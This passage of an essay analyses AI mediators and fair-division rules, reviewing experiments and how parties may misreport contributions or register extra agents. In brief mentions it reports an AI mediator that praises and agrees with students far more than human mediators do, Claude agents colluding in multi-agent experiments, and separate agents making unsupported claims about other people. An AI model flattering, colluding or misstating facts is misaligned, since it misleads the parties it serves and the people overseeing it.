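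Gupta and colleagues tested the method only on simulated parties. In one experiment, ten simulated agents had to agree on where each of them should stand. When the researchers distorted half the agents' utilities without changing their preference order, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions shifted in favour of those agents, while the direction method still gave a balanced result. In another, ten simulated investors shared a portfolio of up to 50 stocks, and the mediator found their preferred directions by asking them to compare options. The mediator got closer to the right answer as it asked more questions, up to 10,000 per investor at every step. People wouldn't answer that many, so in practice an AI model would probably have to answer for them.

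### Mediators that leave the split to the parties

Most AI mediators have no formula like these. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* describes Adri, an AI mediator for disputes too small to justify paying a human mediator, such as a withheld security deposit or a refund that never came. Adri starts by asking each party in a private chat what happened. This matters because if a landlord had no right to keep a tenant's deposit of 1,000, returning 500 is not a fair compromise.

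Other mediators avoid judging the main dispute. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested one that starts only after the parties have reached a deal. Both sides can tell an information fiduciary their secrets, and the fiduciary must not use a secret against the person who shared it. The economist Howard Raiffa proposed a similar procedure in 1985, in which a neutral expert tries to improve a signed agreement and either side can keep the original.

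Settling the price first makes it safer to be honest. A buyer who urgently needs a product will hide the deadline while the price is open, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once they agree on a price, the buyer can reveal the deadline and ask for fast delivery.

Yang and Nyarko paired 344 people to negotiate the sale of a web domain. In one group, the first deal was final. In the other, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for three minutes and then drafted a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both accepted it. Of the 75 pairs who received a proposal, both people accepted in 65, only one did in nine, and neither did in one.

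People with access to the fiduciary rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the other group. They also rated its fairness to both sides higher, at 5.55 compared with 4.84. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that some of this difference may reflect the extra attention these people received, because nobody interviewed the other group. The instructions had also told people that the AI would look for "win-win improvements".

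The fiduciary proposed the original price in 73 of the 75 cases and a lower one in the other two. It also added terms that the parties had left out, such as when the buyer would pay and who would cover the transfer fees. Only 12 of the 75 original deals had any terms besides the price, but all 75 proposals did.

The fiduciary therefore uses whatever split the parties have already negotiated as the new disagreement point. Suppose Ana talked Ben into an 80/20 division, and the fiduciary then finds extra terms worth 10 to each of them. They end up with 90 and 30. Both gain, so both have good reason to accept, but Ben is still 60 behind. If he accepted 20 because he was a poor negotiator or because Ana threatened him, the fiduciary leaves Ana's advantage in place. We also can't tell whether the new terms helped buyers and sellers equally, because Yang and Nyarko asked people how satisfied they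 were and did not put a value on each term.

### Total gains and their division

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) assigned values to the settlement terms. In their experiment, 164 people each played a seller arguing with a customer over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the customer. The two sides had to settle whether the customer would get a refund, whether each would take down a negative review of the other, and who would apologise.

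Each seller divided 100 points among the issues by how much they cared about each. The customer's points were fixed at 57 for a full refund, 16 for getting the seller's review taken down, 14 for keeping the customer's own review up and 13 for an apology. Some disputes had no mediator, some had a human mediator without professional training, and some had an AI mediator that used two versions of GPT-5. Both the human and AI mediators could see both sides' points.

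Talks failed in 47 per cent of disputes with an AI mediator, 58 per cent with a human mediator and 54 per cent with no mediator. These differences could be due to chance. The AI did clearly affect the conversation, however. Sellers' messages became less negative after it spoke, and it suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators.

When the two sides cared about different issues, AI mediation also led to a higher total score than human mediation, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The benefit was clearer for the human sellers than for the AI customer.

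Hale and Gratch scored the two sides separately and added the scores. Each side could get at most 100 points and got zero without a deal, so the relative utilitarian solution maximises this total. The total can hide large differences in who gains, as pairing the customer's points with the sellers' average points shows. The sellers' averages were about 39 for avoiding a refund, 30 for getting the customer's review taken down, 16 for keeping their own review up and 15 for an apology.

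| Settlement | Customer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, both apologise, both reviews come down | 86 | 45 | 131 |
| Full refund, both apologise, only the customer's review comes down | 70 | 61 | 131 |

No other settlement has a higher total than these two, and their totals differ by less than half a point before rounding, so the total alone gives almost no reason to prefer one to the other. The Nash solution clearly favours the second, whose product is 4,270, compared with 3,870 for the first. Hale and Gratch don't report how often the mediators steered people towards the more even kind of deal.

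The AI's instructions were to be neutral and to help the parties reach a voluntary agreement. They also listed reasons to intervene, including a party making unreasonable demands that the other could not meet. This is the closest the instructions come to a standard of fairness, and the model has to decide what counts as unreasonable.

A mediator can influence a settlement before the parties meet. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) describes a system that talks to one person at a time to prepare them for a negotiation. In the study, 38 students imagined a dispute with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty prepared with the AI, which used GPT-4o, and 18 prepared with a professional human mediator. Both groups came to trust their mediator more and became more confident of a good outcome for everyone.

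The AI estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95. But 36.6 per cent of its messages contained praise or agreement, compared with 18.9 per cent of the human mediators' messages. Students rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important on a five-point scale after talking to the AI, but 0.36 points less important after talking to a human mediator.

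Bergen and Kraus take this as a sign that the AI made students more attached to their own demands. The evidence is weak because there were so few students, but such an effect would matter to a mediator who relies on these ratings. Ratings that all rose in the same proportion wouldn't change the Nash solution, but they could change the result of any rule that compares Ana's gains directly with Ben's.

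The researchers then told the AI to agree less and to challenge vague answers. In a second study with 22 students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8 per cent. The students never went on to negotiate, so we don't know whether either version would have led to a fairer agreement.

| Study | What the AI did | Evidence on total gains | Evidence on how the parties divided them |
|---|---|---|---|
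| Yang and Nyarko | Proposed better terms after a deal | Satisfaction ratings only | Price before and after, but no value for the other terms |
| Hale and Gratch | Joined the argument | Combined points | Points for each side, but no measure of how even they were |
| Bergen and Kraus | Prepared one person for talks | None | None |

### Asking a language model to be fair

If a mediator has no formula, its proposals depend partly on what the underlying language model treats as fair. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah tested this in *Don't Try This at Home*. They gave models a list of indivisible items and each person's value for each item, then asked the models to divide the items "fairly", without defining the word.

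They used random problems with two to eight people and 4,835 real ones from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods. For each division, they measured how close it came to being envy-free up to one item, how much total value it produced, and the product of the people's values. For comparison, they ran three standard procedures on the same problems: taking turns, maximising the sum of values, and maximising their product, which is the Nash rule for goods.

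The Nash rule did better than every language model on all of these measures. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest. In random problems with five items per person, it left less envy than maximising the sum and produced more total value than taking turns. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, and the models' results declined as the problems grew.

These models date from 2024, and Cookson and colleagues told them to answer without showing any reasoning. Current models are much better at mathematics and can write a program that finds the exact Nash solution for a typical estate, so the older models' failures on large problems are probably out of date.

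Cookson and colleagues tested how wording affected what the models treated as fair. They described the same problem as dividing objects among people, heirlooms among siblings after a parent's death, or machines among teams in a company, and the description made little difference. Asking for a specific goal, such as the largest product, also had only a small effect, and the models' default notion of fairness generally worked about as well as an explicit instruction.

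But the descriptions gave the models no reason to favour anyone. The siblings' prompt described an inheritance without mentioning any sibling caring for the parent, and the tests of fairness assumed equal entitlements. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model that favours no sibling or team in these problems would give more to a sibling who had provided care, or to one whom the will favoured.

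Some experiments put language models in unequal positions, but as negotiators for one side. *LLM Rationalis?* compares four models with human negotiators and includes six scenarios in which one side has more power. People adapted smoothly to their situation, while the models kept aiming for fixed points near the extremes of the range of possible deals, whatever their leverage. Liang and Xu's agents, by contrast, responded to stated patience. We can't infer from either result how a model would divide the gains if it worked for both sides.

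None of these studies tested whether an AI mediator's proposal changes when one party has a larger contribution, claim or need, so they provide no evidence on whether current AI mediators would reward Ana for working three times as many hours as Ben, honour a contract that promised her more, or make sure she could pay her rent.

Researchers could test this with the method that Yaari and Bar-Hillel used on people. They would give an AI mediator two disputes with identical utilities and disagreement points, and describe the numbers as needs in one and as tastes in the other. A mediator that applies the Nash solution to those numbers will propose the same division both times. A language model that reads the full descriptions might propose different divisions, and so might Mediator.ai, because its estimates come from interviews in which the parties can explain why they deserve more. If the proposals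 differed, the researchers could remove one fact at a time to see which ones affected the proposal.

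## What goes wrong when a mediator sets unequal weights?

Once Ana and Ben learn which facts raise a party's share, each has a reason to misstate them. Current AI mediators are vulnerable to such misstatements because they get most of their information by interviewing the parties. Unequal weights also give people a reason to pose as several parties, and can favor whoever has the better AI agent. Even honest parties may disagree about which standard of fairness the weights should reflect.

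### False reports

Suppose Ana contributed 60 to the venture and Ben contributed 40. The mediator divides the 100 they earned in proportion to the contributions they report. If Ana is honest and Ben reports 90, his share is

90/(60 + 90) = 60%

so he gets 60 instead of 40. Ana can win back her 60 by reporting 135, and Ben can then go higher still. A larger report always brings a larger share, so neither has a reason to stop. If the mediator refuses to believe any figure above 200, both report 200 and get 50 each. A rule meant to reward Ana's larger contribution then produces an equal split.

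Symmetric rules reward lying too. The economists Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed this in 1979 for two people who divide a single good under the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In the earlier example, Ana's aversion to risk left her with a third of the good under the Nash solution. If she claims to be neutral about risk, she gets half. This is her best report whatever Ben says, as long as the mediator wouldn't believe someone who claimed to enjoy risk. Ben has the same incentive, so they both claim neutrality and split the good equally, whatever their true preferences are. Unequal weights don't remove the incentive. If Ana's weight is twice Ben's, the same lie raises her share from half to two thirds.

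Parties can also exaggerate what they would earn without an agreement. When Ana and Ben divide 100 under the Nash solution, each extra unit that Ana claims she could earn alone raises her award by half a unit. Ben gains slightly more, 0.6, from the first extra unit he adds to his contribution. But Ana's lie is riskier because it can make an agreement look impossible, which an inflated contribution never does. If both partners claim they could earn 55 alone, the mediator will conclude that they have nothing to gain from working together.

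The best remedy is to use records that neither party controls, such as bank transfers or time logs kept during the work, and to audit the rest. Suppose an audit always reveals the truth and a liar forfeits their whole share. Ben gets 40 if he is honest. If a false report would bring him x, the mediator must audit such reports with a probability of at least

1 − 40/x

The audit probability must be one third for the report of 90, which would bring him 60, and one half for a report of 240, which would bring him 80. Larger claims therefore need more frequent audits. But a mediator usually has no power to take away someone's share, so the parties would have to agree to the penalty in advance. They may hesitate, because an honest partner who had lost her records could forfeit her whole share.

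In larger groups, partners can report on each other. If Ana's report affects only the relative sizes of the other partners' shares, she can't raise her own share by lying. Geoffroy de Clippel, Hervé Moulin and Nicolaus Tideman published such a method for four or more partners in 2008, and proved that with three partners no such method can always follow the reports when they all agree. Even in a larger group, two partners could agree to praise each other. AI agents might also do this. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion in experiments with groups of its Claude agents.

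No formula fully removes the problem. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 about a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item. When neither can be sure that a sale is worthwhile, no procedure can make honesty the best policy for both, leave neither worse off, run without outside money and still complete every worthwhile sale. In the earlier house sale, the owner valued the house at £50,000 and the buyer at £70,000. If the owner claims to need £64,000 and the buyer claims to have only £58,000, a mediator who believes them will find no price that both can accept, and they will lose a £20,000 surplus.

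### False identities

Suppose the mediator now gives every agent an equal share. Ana and Ben would get 50 each, but if Ana registers a second agent under another name, she has two of the three agents and gets two thirds of the money. Computer security researchers call this a Sybil attack. It used to require accomplices or forged papers, but setting up a second AI agent may take only a few minutes.

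The table shows Ana's share of the 100 when she and Ben really contributed equally. In the second row, bargaining power grows with the square root of a side's size, which is one of the rules that Chae and Moulin's axioms allow.

| What the mediator counts | 1 agent for Ana | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 50 | 66.7 | 80 | 90 |
| Square root of the agents on each side | 50 | 58.6 | 66.7 | 75 |
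| Sides | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Verified contributions | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Counting sides works only if the mediator knows that Ana's agents are on the same side. If her second agent poses as an unrelated third party, she gets two thirds again. Counting contributions is safer, because Ana gains nothing by dividing her 50 between two names. But she can still lie about how much she contributed, so the mediator has to check records.

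When the rule does have to count people, the best remedy is to fix the list of parties before anyone knows the rule and to link each agent to a person or company on that list. If the partnership contract names only Ana and Ben, a third agent has no standing. Checking identities without such a list is much less effective, because Ana's brother could pass the check despite having no part in the business, and so could subsidiaries that a company legally creates.

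Open markets have no such list. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), consider using auctions to allocate resources fairly between AI agents. If an auction gave every agent the same budget, anyone who ran two agents would have twice as much to spend. A registration fee could discourage this, but genuine newcomers would have to pay it too, and it would have to grow with the amount at stake. Ana's second identity is worth 16.7 to her when she and Ben divide 100, and 167 when they divide 1,000.

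### Better negotiating agents

A mediator who sets weights by bargaining power may look at how well the parties' agents haggle. The weights would then depend partly on which AI model each party uses.

Bergemann and colleagues measured how much the choice of model matters in a negotiation. Five models negotiated the prices of 600 products. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each agent was given its own limit, the most it could pay or the least it could accept, but not the other agent's. For 400 of the products, these limits allowed a deal.

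OpenAI's o3 did best as both buyer and seller. When a deal was possible and the agents reached one, o3 took an average of 47.2 per cent of the surplus as a buyer and 77.0 per cent as a seller. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took 24.3 per cent as a buyer, and although it conceded quickly, it closed fewer deals than any other buyer. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times the lowest price it could accept, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then came down quickly enough to close 95.6 per cent of possible deals.

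Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (December 2026) presented a Yale analysis as new, but it almost certainly describes the same study as Bergemann and colleagues' April paper rather than a second one that confirms it. Both report the same number of negotiations and models, and three of the four institutional affiliations in the April paper are at Yale. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may rank differently.

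When o3 sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller got 88.4 per cent of the surplus and the buyer got 11.6 per cent. In the weighted Nash solution for dividing money, those shares correspond to weights of about 7.6 to 1. A mediator that adopted these weights would favour the seller because of the difference in the two models' skill and the seller's advantage of naming the first price.

Other studies confirm that agents differ in how much they win. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents against the same simulated opponents, so differences between opponents could not explain the results. The leading models closed nearly all possible deals but took different amounts of the surplus. *PieArena* (2026) reports that the best agents now negotiate about as well as MBA students, so someone who bargains without an agent may also be at a disadvantage.

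People disadvantaged by unequal weights may not notice. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. The company secretly gave some people its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent.

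Yet people rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Averages near the middle could hide complaints in opposite directions, but people's rankings of their results were also mixed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A mediator therefore has to check whether one side had a weaker agent even when nobody complains.

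Better instructions may not make up for a weaker model. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices. Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), in which agents traded books, again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. Instructions may still matter, though. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran over 180,000 negotiations between agents with prompts from competition entrants, and found that principles from human negotiation theory remained crucial.

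Giving both sides the same model does not ensure an even split. When o3 negotiated with itself, the seller took 67.7 per cent of the surplus. With DeepSeek-V3 on both sides, the seller took 51.5 per cent, so the seller's advantage depends on the model. Another possible remedy is to restrain the agents, and *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. But a user whose agent holds back will lose to someone with an unrestrained agent.

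A better remedy is to have one mediator collect both sides' information and apply the rule directly, so that the agents never haggle. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The users shared resources such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The single agent produced better results for the group in all four settings. In the setting that included group orders and bookings, it fulfilled a targeted request about twice as often as the teams did, according to the paper version. Some of the separate agents also made unsupported claims about other people, so a mediator should not treat an agent's statements as evidence.

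These results measure how well the group did as a whole, so a single mediator could still divide the gains unfairly. The mediator also has to understand what people want. After a five-minute chat in Project Swap, an agent's ranking of two books matched its user's 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Longer interviews might help, but a party could still use a strong AI agent to prepare its answers.

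### Disagreement about the rule

Honest parties with equally good agents can still fail to agree because they want different rules. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), using simple learning agents that predate current language models. In one of their games, two agents each choose between two plans. If both choose plan A, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose plan B, they get 2 each. If they choose different plans, they get nothing.

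Someone who maximises the total picks A, which totals 5 to B's 4. An egalitarian picks B. The Nash solution picks a coin toss between the plans, which gives the agents 3 and 1.5 on average, the largest product. All three standards are impartial, but if one agent follows the first and the other follows the second, both get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. Agents trained on the same standard of fairness did slightly worse than agents that had trained as a pair, and those trained on different standards did much worse. In a more complex game, some agents with different standards mistook the other's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

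The researchers then gave agents a set of acceptable standards and let them switch when the other agent seemed to be following a different one. Cooperation now failed only when the two sets had no standard in common. But an agent that accepts both equality and the largest total will always end up with equality if the other agent accepts nothing else, so the less flexible agent decides the standard.

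In later experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, language models could send each other messages. These experiments did not test conflicting standards of fairness, but the teams still did worse than a single agent. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when the agents shared a budget, but someone must have the authority to choose both.

Ana and Ben could instead bargain over the rule. In the earlier shortfall, they had claims of 90 and 60 but only 100 to divide. Ana wants equal losses, which would give her 65, and Ben wants equal awards, which would give her 50. Both know these figures, so in arguing about the rule they are arguing over 15 units of money. If they toss a coin between the rules, Ana expects 57.5. If they apply the Nash solution to the range between the two awards, she gets 50, the amount Ben wanted her to get. She will therefore reject the Nash solution as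 a way to choose the rule, and they still have to agree on a method for choosing it.

The economist Eric van Damme studied a way out of this regress in 1986. Two people each name a bargaining solution, and neither may get more than their own solution would give them. If they can't both get that much, they remove the outcomes that exceed these limits, apply both solutions to what is left, and repeat.

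Suppose Ana and Ben do this with the good from the earlier examples, and Ana names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution while Ben names the Nash solution. Ana first demands 38 per cent of the good. Her demand falls to 36 per cent after one round and 34 after two, and it keeps falling towards one third, because each limit on her largest possible gain lowers what her solution gives her. Ben's demand stays at two thirds, because removing outcomes that the Nash solution didn't select doesn't change its result. Van Damme showed that if both people must name symmetric solutions that meet a few other conditions, neither can do better than naming the Nash solution.

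Ana can still object that the procedure favours the Nash solution, so the dispute shifts to the choice of procedure. The procedure also can't settle a dispute about weights. Suppose the two parties are dividing 100 units of money, and each proposes a weighted Nash solution that gives that party 90. Both solutions satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, so removing outcomes that give either party more than 90 changes neither demand, however many times they repeat the procedure.

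### Who may set the weights?

The regress ends when the parties accept someone's authority to choose. The parties themselves have the strongest claim to that authority, especially if they choose the weights before they know whom the weights will favour. If Ana and Ben agree before starting work that hours worked will count, neither can later complain that the mediator invented the rule.

Consent to unequal weights means less when one side wrote the contract. Suppose a landlord's standard lease gives the landlord three times the tenant's weight in any dispute. A tenant who needed somewhere to live may have had no real choice but to sign it. An agreement also can't entitle its two parties to take money from someone who never signed it, such as another creditor.

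The law can protect people in both situations, and it already sets many unequal shares, for example by ranking the creditors of an insolvent company. A mediator who follows such a law doesn't need to decide for herself who deserves more. But the law has no rule for dividing housework or a shared calendar, and parties in different countries may face conflicting laws.

A mediator has the weakest claim to choose the weights, because nobody gave her the right to decide what one party owes the other. The parties can refuse her proposal, but this protects them only if she tells them about the weights, because they can't work them out from the proposal alone.

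The company that runs an AI mediator can set the same default for thousands of disputes, and it might also sell negotiating agents to one of the parties. A published rule helps only if people who are harmed can reach someone with the authority to put things right. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between them, and asks whether people harmed as a result will be able to reach anyone with that authority.

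An AI mediator can also favour one side without anyone choosing this. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reports that Harvard and MIT researchers examined 86,000 responses from AI models and found that salary advice for otherwise identical candidates differed widely between men and women. The study concerned advice, but similar assumptions could affect a mediated salary. Suppose an employer would pay up to $110,000 and a candidate would accept $90,000. The symmetric Nash solution sets the salary at $100,000. If the model assumes that the candidate would accept $80,000 because she is a woman, the salary falls to $95,000, even though both sides have equal weight.

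A tester can catch this by changing only the candidate's gender and checking whether the proposal changes. Swapping the names Ana and Ben tests whether the mediator satisfies anonymity. These tests can miss indirect clues, such as a career gap, and they can't settle whether a disclosed fact *should* affect the result.

### Comparing the two errors

Choosing equal weights can also be a mistake. If Ana should get 60 of the 100 and the mediator proposes 50, she loses 10. If they should get 50 each and the mediator proposes 60 for Ana, Ben also loses 10. But the parties can check an equal split without knowing the mediator's reasoning. An equal split also can't take more than 50 from what either person should get, while a badly chosen weight can take almost all of it.

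But equal weights consistently give too little to anyone with a strong claim to more. If Ana works three times as many hours as Ben every year and hours should count, equal division gives her 25 a year less than she is due. She may leave or work less, which would harm Ben too.

Whether unequal weights do more harm than an equal split also depends on how accurately the mediator can estimate the right share. Suppose Ana should get 55 out of 100, but the mediator's estimates typically miss by 10 in either direction. An equal split misses by only 5, so following the estimate would usually do more harm than splitting equally.

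A mediator can reduce this risk by moving only part of the way from an equal split to her estimate. Suppose the right shares in similar disputes average 50 and typically differ from it by t, while her estimates typically miss the right share by e. Among proposals that move a fixed fraction of the way, the one with the smallest average squared error uses the fraction

t²/(t² + e²)

If t and e are both 10, she should move halfway from 50 to her estimate, so an estimate of 70 becomes a proposal of 60. If her estimates typically miss by 20, she should move only a fifth of the way and propose 54. Moving part of the way also reduces the gain from lying. If she moves halfway, Ben's false report of 90 would raise his share from 45 to 55, a gain of 10 instead of the 20 he would gain if she moved all the way.

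This adjustment assumes that the errors are as likely to favour one party as the other. If the mediator's estimates consistently favour people who describe their work well, the proposals will still favour them, though by less. To estimate either t or e, the mediator also needs past disputes in which someone established the right shares.
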